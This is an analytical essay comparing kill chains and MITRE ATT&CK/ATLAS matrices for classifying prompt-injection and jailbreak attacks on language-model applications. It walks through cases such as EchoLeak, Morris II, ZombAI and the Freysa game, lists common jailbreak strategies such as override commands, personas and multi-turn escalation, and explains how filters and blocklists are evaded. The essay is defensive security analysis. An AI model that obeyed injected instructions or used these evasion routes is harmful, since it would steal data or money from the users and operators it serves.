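Brodt and colleagues rebuilt the kill chain for language models. They argue that prompt injection has become a way to deliver malware, which they call promptware. It consists of text, images or audio that get a model to misuse the permissions of the application around it. Their chain has seven stages, as Lockheed Martin's does, but only three of the stage names are the same, and the meanings of those three have shifted.

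*Initial access* is the prompt injection. It begins with the attacker's first move, such as sending a calendar invitation, and ends when the injected text is in the context window. It includes any disguise that gets the text past a human reader or an input filter, such as characters that the model reads but the screen doesn't show.

*Privilege escalation* is the jailbreak. On an ordinary computer, privilege is a recorded property of an account, such as having administrator rights. A language model has no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues redefine privilege as the model's willingness to do things that it can do but has learned, or been told, not to. Persuasion enters their chain at this stage, which is also the hardest to observe. No log records when a model became willing, so an analyst has to infer it from what the model did next.

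*Reconnaissance* happens after the break-in instead of before it. The injected text gets the model to list the files, tools and databases it can reach, and the attack proceeds from there. This could be useful to an attacker who plants text on a web page without knowing which application will read it, but an attacker who already knows the target can skip this stage.

*Persistence*, which used to mean a program on a disk, now takes two forms according to Brodt and colleagues. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the attacker's text stays in an email, a document or a calendar entry and takes effect again whenever the application fetches it. The Morris II worm, which researchers demonstrated in March 2024, remained in a mailbox until an email assistant retrieved it while drafting a new message. Retrieval depends on what the user asks, and Brodt and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their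 paper that newer content tends to push the old text down the rankings.

In retrieval-independent persistence, the planted instruction gets into the assistant's memory, the notes that some products add to every conversation. This is the stronger kind of persistence because the instruction is present whatever the user asks about. An attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware used it in September 2024.

*Command and control* requires persistence and an application that fetches material from the internet. In an attack called ZombAI, a planted memory led ChatGPT to visit a GitHub page at the start of each conversation and follow the instructions there. The attacker could change the instructions by editing the page.

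In *lateral movement*, the attack spreads to other tools, applications or people. Morris II copied itself into outgoing emails. In another demonstration, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to open Zoom and stream video of the user.

*Actions on objective* covers the final harm, which may be theft, fraud, a physical effect or running the attacker's code. Running that code can restart the old chain. *Promptware* attacks that run code often continue as ordinary malware attacks, and *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) describes the same progression for agents that carry out security tests. In one of its attacks, the agent broke into a decoy server, downloaded a file the attacker had left there, inspected it and ran it, without any explicit prompt injection. An attacker who gains control of the host machine can then proceed to installation and command and control in the 2011 sense.

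### EchoLeak in the new stages

Brodt and colleagues divide EchoLeak into four stages: initial access by email, privilege escalation, persistence that depends on retrieval, and data theft. This describes the attack better than the classic chain would, because it includes the possibility that the email could sit in a mailbox and take effect later.

The privilege escalation entry, "Auto RAG mix", is doubtful, though. It seems to refer to Copilot combining the attacker's email with the company's own files through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of fetching documents for a model to use. This doesn't resemble a jailbreak, because Copilot was already allowed to read those files and there was no refusal to get past. McHugh separates two things that "privilege escalation" covers in this literature: getting past a refusal, and misusing access that the agent already has. EchoLeak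 mainly involves the second. Brodt and colleagues themselves say that initial access may be enough when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway, and on that reading EchoLeak has three stages.

Other entries in the same column have similar problems. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) separates how attack text is built from how it reaches the model. The "role-play" label given to Morris II describes how the text is built, while "Auto RAG mix" describes how it arrived. Freysa's entry is "tool confusion", but the text accompanying the table explains the same attack as role-playing as an administrator. Both happened in the same message, but the column has room for only one label.

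Of the 33 cases with an entry in this column, 22 are labelled either "instruction override" or "control bypass". No entry mentions authority, urgency or an earlier commitment. The authority appeal would get three stages: a direct prompt, a jailbreak and a forbidden answer. Freysa gets the same three stages, as does ArtPrompt, an attack that hides a forbidden word in a picture made of typed characters. The chain can include persuasion but doesn't distinguish it from anything else that makes a model comply.

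EchoLeak also took a lot of preparation, since the researchers had to learn how Copilot retrieved emails and which image addresses the browser would accept. That work would count as reconnaissance in Lockheed Martin's kill chain, but the reconnaissance row is blank in the promptware chain because the email itself didn't probe anything.

### What the survey of 36 cases shows

To show that attacks have grown longer, Brodt and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

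| Period | Cases | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3.8 |

No case has more than five stages. The abstract gives the number of cases with four or more stages as at least 21, but the introduction gives it as at least 15, which is the figure for the last period alone. Counting the individual rows gives 22, which matches the paper's summary table.

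Some stages appear in far more cases than others. All 36 cases have initial access and an action on the objective, and 33 have privilege escalation. Persistence appears in 17 and lateral movement in 11. Only ZombAI and Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, have command and control run through prompts, and Reprompt's foothold lasted only for the session. Only one case, from August 2024, has reconnaissance.

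Brodt and colleagues describe a steady increase over three years, but most of the increase in the averages came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on three cases. The share of cases with four or more stages rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 71 percent afterward, but this difference would disappear if three of the later cases were one stage shorter. Morris II reached the maximum of five stages in March 2024, and no later case has exceeded it.

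The choice of cases also matters. According to the paper's reference list, 12 of the 36 cases come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger. Three of the nine five-stage attacks come from papers by Nassi, one of the chain's authors, as does the only case of reconnaissance. This isn't improper, since Nassi's group did some of the earliest work of this kind. But most of the cases are demonstrations, and unlike a thief who can empty a wallet with one message, a researcher who wants to show something new has a reason to add a stage that nobody has shown before.

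The coding also leaves room for judgment. An email in a mailbox counts as persistence, but a poisoned web page doesn't, although a search assistant could find it again just as easily. The paper's definition refers to "external data stores", which weakens the argument that the email differs because it sits in the victim's own archive. If web pages counted throughout the table, most of the trend would disappear, with the share of attacks with four or more stages at 67 percent in both 2023 and 2024 and 76 percent after that.

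The coding of some attacks changed between versions of the paper. The January 2026 version by Brodt and colleagues had five stages and seven cases, and it treated command and control as a form of persistence. Two of those cases have a different persistence entry in the later table, and one of the two, ZombieAgent, also has different entries for privilege escalation and lateral movement. These changes may simply be corrections. Still, if the same researchers can code an attack in two ways, analysts at different companies will probably code it differently too.

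The January version also said that several attacks had completed the whole chain. With two stages added, the same attacks cover five of seven, so how complete an attack looks depends partly on which stages the framework lists.

The remaining explanation, and probably the main reason for whatever trend is real, is that agents can do more. An attack can't persist in a chatbot that has no memory, or spread to other systems from one that has no tools. Brodt and colleagues similarly tie an attack's severity to the permissions of the compromised application. Coding assistants, which can run programs and often have access to passwords, account for seven of the 21 latest cases. Finding out whether attackers have also become more skilled would require following a single product over time. Microsoft 365 Copilot appears twice in the table, in August 2024 and as EchoLeak in June 2025, and both attacks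 have the same four stages.

### NVIDIA's chain

NVIDIA's 2025 *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. It adds a loop, called iterate/pivot, for agents that plan and act repeatedly.

Recon comes first, as in the 2011 kill chain. The attacker finds out how text can get into the model, which tools the application has and where its filters sit. In the poison stage, the attacker puts text where the model will read it, and in the hijack stage, the model acts on it. The chain has no separate stage for overcoming a refusal. Command and control and the spread to other users are part of the loop, since an agent that works in cycles can fetch new instructions in each cycle.

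NVIDIA works through an example that resembles EchoLeak. An attacker learns that a company's assistant draws on posts from a developer forum, and writes one with instructions in invisible characters. When another user asks about the subject, the assistant retrieves the post and prepares the related internal documents for theft, and the user's browser sends them out. Persistence is "automatic" because the post stays in the database until someone removes it. The attack doesn't use the loop because the application follows a fixed procedure.

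EchoLeak fits this scheme more easily, because the researchers' preparation counts as recon and nobody has to decide whether Copilot was jailbroken. Freysa has four stages here (recon, poison, hijack and impact) and three in the promptware chain. But hijack is a very broad category. It groups a false claim of authority with hidden characters and plain commands, so an analyst learns even less from it about why the model complied.

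Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* reduces the sequence to four steps, on the grounds that command and control and lateral movement both happen through an agent's successive tool calls. Because kill chains may have four, five or seven stages, two teams that each report a "three-stage attack" may not be describing similar events.

### What a chain predicts when stages are optional

Real attacks don't follow the stages in order. A message can persuade a model before the model reveals anything about its tools, or it can skip both steps and go straight to the theft. McHugh treats the promptware chain as one way to view an operation, useful alongside a description of the attack text, and advises against forcing every attack into a sequential diagram.

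Brodt and colleagues concede that attackers may skip stages, combine them or carry them out at the same time, and they call the chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy." That is a reasonable defense of it as a checklist. But the 2011 chain's promise that one defense can stop an attack depended on a stronger claim, that every stage is necessary. If persistence is optional, preventing it stops only the attacks that need it, and would not have stopped the attack on Freysa.

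Only initial access and actions on objective occur in all 36 cases, and they do so almost by definition, because an attack has to get in somehow and do something. Brodt and colleagues, summarizing their work for the website Lawfare, advise defenders to assume that initial access will succeed. The final action is then the only stage at which a defense could stop every attack. This advice reverses the original strategy of Hutchins and colleagues, who wanted to catch attackers earlier because they thought that defenders who react only after a break-in are bound to be too late.

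Some of the kill chain's predictions still hold for language model applications. Command and control through prompts needs some form of persistence, so a product that keeps no memory and clears its context should be safe from it. An application that can't reach other systems shouldn't spread an infection. These predictions are useful when designing a product, but they are about what the application allows, and a list of its permissions would support them without a kill chain.

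The order of events can also help with detection. *ChainWatch* (2026) assigns a stage number to each tool call that an agent makes and raises an alarm when the numbers jump. In its example of financial fraud, an agent checks a balance (stage 1), lists the payees (stage 2), adds a new one (stage 4) and transfers money (stage 6). The jump from stage 2 to stage 4 would set off the alarm. Because the method treats a skipped stage as evidence of an attack, the objection that attackers skip stages does not count against it. But a customer paying a new plumber would produce the same four calls. The method also would not help in Freysa, where the only suspicious call was the payout.

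Finer stages may be more useful than broad ones. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) divides an attack like EchoLeak into retrieving the email, getting past the defenses, calling a tool, passing the check on what the tool is told to do, and reaching the attacker's goal. These steps differed substantially in difficulty and in how well detection worked on unfamiliar data. An engineer can test each step, which makes this division closer to what the Lockheed Martin paper offered than a stage called "privilege escalation", which an analyst can only infer.

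### Stages with few defenses

Brodt and colleagues also sorted 21 classes of defense by the stage each addresses. They found three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Much of the work on defenses has gone into keeping injected text out and training models to refuse.

The gap at reconnaissance is less alarming than it sounds, given one case in 36, and it partly reflects where the stage sits in the chain. NVIDIA puts reconnaissance before entry and has several defenses for it, such as removing details from error messages and watching for users who probe the system. Reconnaissance is harder to prevent once the attacker's text is inside, because an agent needs information about its tools to do its job, and it is difficult to stop an instruction the agent has already accepted from exploiting that information. The Brodt and colleagues article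 in Lawfare still recommends "constraining reconnaissance."

Most of the 21 defenses only make a successful attack less likely. Brodt and colleagues class two as outright prevention: keeping untrusted text away from the model that issues commands, and running the agent's actions in a sealed environment. Both take a lot of work to install and restrict what the product can do. Fixed rules on what the agent may do can also amount to prevention if they are strict enough.

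The paper lists seven defenses for the last stage. One of them, asking a person to approve important actions, would have protected Freysa's money but also ended the game. Most of the seven cover tool calls or private data, and the authority appeal involves neither. Only rules about what the conversation itself may contain would clearly apply to it.

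## Technique matrices and where persuasion falls in them

In a technique matrix, an analyst marks the methods that an attack used. The matrix doesn't assume that an attack passes through every stage, so a short attack like the one on Freysa gets fewer marks. MITRE maintains two such matrices, ATT&CK for ordinary computer systems and ATLAS for AI systems. Together they cover most of the technical steps in the Freysa and EchoLeak attacks, but they explain much less about why a model complied.

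### How ATT&CK is built

Each column of ATT&CK is a tactic, something the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting in or getting data out. Each cell is a technique, one way of achieving it, and many techniques have sub-techniques. The current version came out on October 13, 2026. MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2026), list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the matrix for corporate systems.

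A typical entry describes the method, lists groups known to have used it, and links to mitigations and detection strategies. A mitigation is a general precaution, such as training users. A detection strategy describes suspicious behavior, and its "analytics" specify what to look for on a particular platform, such as Windows or an online email service. There are 703 detection strategies, almost as many as there are techniques and sub-techniques, but only 44 mitigations. Looking up an attack's label therefore tends to turn up more information about detecting the attack than about preventing it.

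### The persuasion of people in ATT&CK

ATT&CK has several entries for deceiving people. Phishing is a technique for gaining initial access and has separate sub-techniques for attachments, links, messages through outside services and phone calls. User Execution covers what the victim then does, such as opening a malicious file. The 2009 emails to Lockheed Martin about an aerospace conference and about celebrities without makeup would both count as phishing with an attachment, although one appealed to professional interest and the other to curiosity.

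In April 2026 MITRE added a broader technique, *Social Engineering*, whose entry mentions building trust, threatening repercussions and creating urgency. But its only sub-techniques are impersonation and email spoofing, so an analyst has to record an attacker's use of urgency in a comment.

The impersonation page, also part of MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), gives 24 examples, including attackers who posed as tax authorities, recruiters, diplomats and IT support staff. A person might obey a tax office out of fear and a recruiter out of hope, but both cases get the same number, T1684.001. One example, a program called NPPSPY that hid behind a misspelled label in the Windows registry, seems to involve no persuasion.

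MITRE files social engineering under a new tactic called Stealth. Its April release notes, *Updates* (2026), describe splitting the old Defense Evasion column into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to SCYTHE, a security company, Stealth covers methods that keep the attacker hidden while the defender's tools run normally. Persuasion fits that description because the victim is an authorized user, so a password reset or a payment looks legitimate in the logs. The column describes the attacker's advantage over the defender, but not how the attacker influenced the victim.

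Leaving out the type of persuasion is sensible when the victims are human. The mitigations for social engineering are extra verification for sensitive requests, auditing and user training. Calling the supposed executive back on a known number works whether the impostor used flattery or threats. Recording the type would matter more if the right defense depended on it, and there is some evidence that it does for language models. In the SEA experiments, the safety instruction worked far better against purely social attacks than against those with overt commands.

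### What ATLAS adds

MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as modeled on ATT&CK and complementary to it. The main difference is that the evidence for ATLAS includes realistic demonstrations by researchers and red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) as well as real attacks. ATLAS can therefore list a method before criminals adopt it, but it also mixes proven threats with possible ones.

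Since September 2025, each technique in MITRE's ATLAS has carried a maturity label. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means it has been used in a real incident. The labels aren't fully reliable. In the July 2026 data (MITRE's *ATLAS*, 2026), phishing with deepfakes is only "feasible", although the same entry cites a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

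ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 in November. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* also lists 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies for November. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, 14 of them linked to ATT&CK tactics. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on a particular model. The release's technique numbers run from 0 to 115 with at least two gaps, so it has at most 114 techniques.

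Much of ATLAS's growth came from Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Sixteen organizations contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and produced scripts that let a company try prompt injection on its own chatbot.

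Many of the 2026 additions concern the systems around a model, such as poisoned tools, stolen session cookies and malicious updates to software that agents rely on. Deepfake phishing, added in April, involves persuading people rather than models.

The case studies break an incident into steps and assign each step a technique, so they show how techniques combine. Not all of them involve language models. One that MITRE highlighted in 2023 covers an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system that caused more than $77 million in losses. The attacker had to fool an image classifier, which can't be persuaded by argument.

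### Four entries for one message

Four ATLAS techniques deal directly with attack text, and a single message can qualify for all of them.

*LLM Prompt Crafting* covers writing a prompt that gets past a system's defenses, including testing versions until one works reliably. An attacker would choose between a false claim of authority and a fictional frame at this stage, but the entry has no sub-techniques for such choices. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Crafting*, a May 2026 copy of the data on an independent site, also lists no mitigations, which is understandable because a defender can't stop someone from writing a prompt.

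*LLM Prompt Obfuscation* covers hiding the text from people or filters. MITRE's examples are tiny or invisible text, instructions inside images, and encodings. EchoLeak's email got past the classifier without any of these, because it read like a message to an employee. The definition is broad enough to include that, but an analyst who went by the examples would leave it out.

*LLM Prompt Injection* has three sub-techniques: direct, indirect and triggered. Triggered injection, added in November 2025, takes effect when a user or the system does something in the victim's environment. These categories overlap. EchoLeak was indirect because its instructions arrived in an email, but it could also count as triggered because they took effect only when the employee asked a question.

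PromptRiskDB shows prompt injection in the column for Execution, a tactic that MITRE defines as running malicious code. The placement makes sense if attack text functions as code, though the definition doesn't mention text.

*LLM Jailbreak* covers getting past other guardrails as well as safety training. The entry comes closest to describing how persuasion works, because it lists nine common strategies:

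- commands that claim to override earlier instructions
- giving the model a role or persona
- fiction and hypothetical cases
- asking for an analysis or template that contains the forbidden content
- escalation over several turns
- demanding a strict output format
- encoding, translation or euphemism
- presenting compliance as necessary for the main task
- adding words of agreement to the end of the prompt

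Escalation over several turns resembles Cialdini's principle of commitment. His other six principles, including authority and social proof, have no clear counterpart in the ATLAS list, although MITRE notes that the list is incomplete. The bigger limitation is that the strategies are only bullet points in a description, without codes of their own, so a company can't use ATLAS codes to count how many of its jailbreaks relied on fiction and how many on escalation.

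ATLAS has an entry for impersonation, defined as posing as a trusted party to "persuade and trick a target" into acting. MITRE evidently had human targets in mind, since the entry's platform is "Enterprise", while the platforms for prompt injection and jailbreaks are "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI". The definition's wording would still fit a user who falsely claims to be an administrator. PromptRiskDB's *Impersonation* lists no mitigations for the entry.

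### Labeling the three attacks

With the July 2026 release, an analyst might label the attacks like this:

| Part of the attack | Freysa | EchoLeak | Authority appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Discover LLM System Information; LLM Prompt Crafting | Retrieval Content Crafting; LLM Prompt Crafting | LLM Prompt Crafting |
| Getting the text to the model | Prompt Injection: Direct | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; Prompt Injection: Indirect | Prompt Injection: Direct |
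| Getting past a rule | LLM Jailbreak | None | LLM Jailbreak |
| Using the application | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases; LLM Response Rendering | None |
| Avoiding notice | None | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | None |
| Harm outside the system | Financial Harm | None, since nobody used it on a real target | Possibly Societal Harm |

ATLAS works best on EchoLeak. *LLM Response Rendering* covers stealing private data through an image's web address, which is almost exactly what the researchers did, and it points to a specific defense, controlling which images the software may load. *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* includes tampering with citations, which is close to what the line in the email did when it kept Copilot from citing that email. The attack warrants several labels because it had several parts that a defender could have blocked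 separately.

In the Freysa case, one action can fit several entries. Reading the agent's public code to learn the names of its functions could count as discovering system keywords, discovering tool definitions or searching code repositories. All three are reasonable, so two analysts could easily choose different ones.

The trick that won the Freysa game has no entry of its own in ATLAS. The nearest is a sub-technique of *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, added in July 2026, for attackers who tamper with a tool's description to change how an agent interprets the tool. Freysa's winner also changed how the agent interpreted a tool, but did it in a chat message, while the sub-technique covers text that belongs to the tool, such as its manual or list of parameters. Classifying attacks by where the text appears makes sense for a defender deciding what to inspect, but it separates two attacks that work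 in the same way.

The authority appeal exposes a worse problem, because ATLAS labels can't distinguish it from its control. In the PNAS experiment, the two versions differed only in whether a famous scientist or a stranger asked, which was the difference the experiment was designed to measure. Both are direct prompt injections that use a fictional scene, and both are jailbreaks when they succeed, so every ATLAS label that applies to one also applies to the other.

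Many of the losing messages in the Freysa game fall under the same techniques as the winning one. A player who posed as a security auditor and the player who won by redefining the payment function were both attempting a direct injection and a jailbreak. A defender reviewing the game would have to reread the messages to learn why one approach failed and the other worked.

### Whether the mitigations would have helped

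ATLAS has three broad mitigations for generative models: training the model (alignment), instructing it (guidelines) and checking what goes in and out (guardrails). When Aim Labs found the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, Microsoft already had two relevant guardrails, a classifier for incoming text and a filter for outgoing links, but both failed. MITRE also recommends screening retrieved documents for untrusted sources, which could have stopped the attack by keeping an outsider's email away from the company's files. This would also have made Copilot less useful, since people want help with email from outsiders.

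For Freysa, the guidelines include telling a model to treat what users write as untrusted data, not as an authority. This can help against someone who announces a new session with administrator access. But Freysa had been clearly told never to pay, and the winner got around that by changing what paying meant. A second instruction might have failed in the same way. Human approval for irreversible actions, which MITRE also recommends, would have stopped the payout.

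MITRE also suggests limiting how many requests a user can send. Freysa's rising price acted as such a limit but didn't prevent the payout. According to the ATLAS entry, these limits may not stop attacks that need few requests.

The models in the authority experiment had all been through safety training, so alignment was in place but only partly effective. Scanning their answers for drug synthesis instructions would probably help more, and would work equally well whether the request came from the scientist or the stranger. This is the best argument against recording persuasion in more detail, because the reason a model produced harmful output matters much less if a defender can reliably recognize that output. The argument is weaker for agents, because a payment to a scammer can look just like a payment to a landlord.

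### The trouble with fixed indicators

Fixed indicators are specific traces that software can match, like the internet address and backdoor that exposed Lockheed Martin's attackers in 2009. Software can similarly check text against a blocklist of known attack messages, but one message can be worded in far too many ways to list.

Suppose an attack message contains ten phrases, each with three equally good wordings. The message then has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions. A blocklist of 1,000 versions would cover less than 2 percent of them, and the attacker could still reorder the sentences or translate the message. An SQL injection can vary too, but it has to remain valid SQL, which gives a filter some structure to look for.

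Fixed indicators are still useful, since some attackers reuse prompts without rewriting them. MITRE notes that people often publish jailbreak prompts that work, and a filter can catch exact copies. A filter can also look for the parts of an attack that have to follow a technical format. EchoLeak's email could have been worded in many ways, but the stolen data had to leave in a web address that a browser would load.

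Looking for typical words has the opposite weakness, because honest people use them too. One of ATT&CK's analytics for impersonation looks for phrases such as "payment" and "wire transfer" in unusual volumes of outgoing mail. Those words alone would trigger far too many false alarms. If 100 of a million messages were attacks, a filter that caught 90 percent of the attacks but also flagged 1 percent of the honest messages would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 would be real. MITRE avoids some of these false alarms by combining the words with other signs, such as a login from an unusual place.

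A classifier that responds to meaning is better than a blocklist because it can recognize wordings it has never encountered. But attacks are just as rare when a classifier screens for them, and attackers can search for wordings it misses, as EchoLeak showed.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defenses, shows how hard it is to fit these attacks into a system built around technical traces. It connects attacks to defenses through digital artifacts, such as files or network traffic. The pages for indirect prompt injection (MITRE's *Indirect*) and for deceiving people (MITRE's *Social Engineering*) list no artifacts yet. This may only mean that nobody has added them, since an email or a web page could serve as an artifact. But that artifact would identify where the message was stored, and honest messages are stored in the same kind of file.

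ATT&CK's newer analytics for social engineering suggest a better approach, which is to look for sensitive actions, such as a password reset or a financial approval, that come soon after an outside message and don't fit the usual pattern. This method doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, but it would need some changes for agents. A person who changes a payment shortly after reading a stranger's email may be acting unusually, whereas an agent does everything shortly after reading something. Timing would reveal little, so a defender would have to know which text led to which action and whether the text's sender had any right to ask for it.

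Even then, many harmful actions would look normal. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense faces a similar problem in its research on insiders, employees who misuse their legitimate access. It is studying how context can separate malicious from innocent uses of ordinary actions such as zipping files. An agent that has fallen for a false story is much like an insider, since its account and permissions are valid.

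### InjectLab's finer matrix

In *InjectLab*, Howard (2025), then a student at Western Governors University, tried to build a matrix just for attacks through prompts. Howard thought ATLAS gave too little detail on methods such as overriding a model's identity. InjectLab has 19 techniques under six tactics: prompt injection, role override, execution hijack, identity deception, output manipulation and multi-agent exploitation.

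Each technique comes with a short test file and advice on detection and mitigation. The file contains an attack prompt, the answer a safe model should give, and an example of an unsafe answer. A small program copies the prompt so that a tester can paste it into a chatbot. The test files make the categories concrete, because analysts who disagree about a technique can at least look at the same example.

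InjectLab would describe the Freysa attack more fully than ATLAS does. The false announcement of administrator access suggests identity deception, the new session with new rules suggests role override, and the unauthorized payment suggests execution hijack. But these three headings are supposed to be tactics, which Howard defines as the attacker's objectives. The player's objective was the money, and overriding the role was a means of getting it. InjectLab's six headings mix methods (identity deception), results (output manipulation) and settings (multi-agent exploitation), so one message can belong under several of them for unrelated reasons.

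Another weakness is that InjectLab's test files contain only one example of each technique. The effect of persuasion depends heavily on wording, so a model that resists that example may still comply with a paraphrase of it.

Howard acknowledges most of this and describes the work as "structured conjecture" more than formal research. InjectLab has no detection rules that a company could load into its monitoring software, and Howard left validation for later. The project shows that a finer matrix is easy to draft, but there is no evidence yet that analysts would apply it consistently or build better defenses with it.

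### Coarse entries or fine ones

One argument for coarse entries is that changing a matrix takes a lot of work. SCYTHE points out that when MITRE split Defense Evasion in April 2026, every detection rule and report that referred to the old column needed an update. MITRE hadn't finished its own updates by July, when the new release of ATLAS still had an undivided Defense Evasion column and its impersonation entry still pointed to ATT&CK's old number, T1656. A matrix with a cell for every jailbreak trick would need changes like this all the time, because attackers develop new prompts as model providers block the old ones.

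Coarse entries are also easier to share. MITRE calls ATT&CK "a common language" for defenders, but people outside security teams benefit too. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Its threat list is traceable to the catalogs of MITRE and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, because insurers refer to both. An underwriter can work with a broad entry such as "indirect prompt injection" but would struggle with a list that separated 40 kinds of persuasion.

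The same study also gives a reason for more detail. Leung and colleagues note that two threats that look alike to a security team can fall under different policies, such as one for social engineering and another for cyberattacks. If a false story leads an agent to send money to a stranger, the company may need to show whether somebody broke into its system or deceived it, and the label "prompt injection" doesn't specify which.

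The stronger argument for detailed categories is that a defense can work against one kind of attack text and fail against another, as SEA's safety instruction did. A company that records both kinds as "jailbreak" could see its jailbreak count fall after adding the instruction and not realize that attacks with overt commands still worked.

Most of the arguments for coarse entries are arguments against changing the cells, and they don't rule out attaching more information to them. CrowdStrike, a security company, gives prompt injections two codes, one for how the text reaches the model and another for the prompting technique. ATLAS could do something similar by numbering the nine strategies in its jailbreak entry and adding the missing forms of persuasion. Existing reports and tools would keep working, and analysts who couldn't tell which strategy an attacker had used could leave the second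 code blank. MITRE would have to test how often analysts agreed when they did fill it in.

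## Weakness lists, severity scores and trust boundaries

ATT&CK and ATLAS catalog what attackers do. Security teams also track flaws in the products under attack, mainly through three connected schemes. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of flaw, and had grown to 956 entries by October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers each flaw found in a particular product. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. All three suit the software around a language model much better than the model itself.

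### Flaws with a location and a fix

Suppose an online shop passes whatever customers type into its search box straight to its database. CWE lists this mistake as SQL injection. Once somebody reports the flaw, it gets a CVE number and a public record of the affected versions, and a CVSS score helps other companies decide how quickly to install the update. All of this assumes that engineers can find the flaw in the product, other people can reproduce it, and the vendor can fix it. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller traces the difficulty of defining an "AI vulnerability" to this assumption of a product defect.

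The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The organization assigning the number considers whether engineers could fix two problems separately, even if no fix exists yet, to tell whether a report describes one vulnerability or two. The rules also forbid rejecting a report only because the product uses AI.

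Some attacks on agents meet these conditions easily. GCVE reproduces an August 2026 record for Strands Agents Tools, Amazon software that lets an agent run Python code after a person consents. A crafted prompt could get the agent to call the code tool through a second tool, with a setting that turned off the consent step. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 fixes this by making the consent step work even when the model has been fooled, though it doesn't make the model any harder to fool.

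The authority appeal is a much worse fit. No line of code makes a model more compliant when a famous scientist asks, because the tendency is spread across the billions of numbers that make up the model. The attack often fails and the control prompt sometimes works too, so one successful run shows little. The developer can train the model further, but this may change its behavior elsewhere and may not stop other wordings of the attack. Freysa falls in between. Its susceptibility to a redefined function couldn't be traced to one place either, but an engineer could have pointed to where the code lacked a spending limit.

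### Prompt injection and SQL injection, step by step

Prompt injection is still first on OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Many security professionals understand it by analogy with SQL injection. David C calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

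Both attacks start when a program pastes a stranger's text into a gap in a command. For the shop, the command is a database query and the text is a search term. In David C's example, a recruiting system tells a model to score a CV against the requirements, and an applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it.

A database then parses the finished query by fixed grammar rules that determine which parts are commands and which are values. If the search term includes a quotation mark that ends the value early, the database treats the rest of the term as commands. A model has no such grammar, so the CV affects its next token in the same way as the recruiter's instructions.

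Programmers fixed the database problem by changing when the stranger's text arrives. In a parameterized query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the search term as a value, which can't change that structure, so the database treats a quotation mark in it as a character to look for. This works for every input, including new kinds of attack.

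Sending a model the instructions and the CV in separate fields doesn't have the same effect, because both end up in one context window. David C lists three ways researchers try to restore the distinction between instructions and data: detecting injection attempts, training models to give instructions priority, and marking which text is data. These methods make attacks harder but don't rule any out.

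A database can store a customer's name without its meaning affecting anything, but a model that summarizes an email has to let the email's meaning affect the summary. The developer wants the email to influence the summary but not what the model does next, and nobody knows how to guarantee that inside a current model. Some designs put the separation outside the model. For example, one model plans the work from the user's request while another, with no tools, reads the untrusted text.

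SQL injection became rare only after years of breaches. David C says researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and another decade of compromises led to safer defaults. David C expects a similar run of breaches from prompt injection if companies keep adding models to products without designing for it.

MITRE is less convinced that the problem is new. It suggests, in a research note in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, that the line between control and data matters less than AI researchers think, since CWE describes insecure behavior whatever its cause. It also says that many reported AI vulnerabilities result from common software weaknesses. That fairly describes the Strands flaw, but it is hard to see which common weakness would explain the authority appeal.

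### The model as a confused deputy

The confused deputy got its name from a case the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held the company's billing file. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, which overwrote the billing records. The usual remedy is to make the program act with the permissions of whoever makes the request.

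David C thinks prompt injection is a worse form of this problem, because a model is "inherently confusable" and no remedy will change that. A designer should therefore assume that injection will succeed and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Ordinary code should enforce the limits on those tools, so that an attacker's wording can't affect them. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. If the remaining risk is still too high, the company may have to do without the model.

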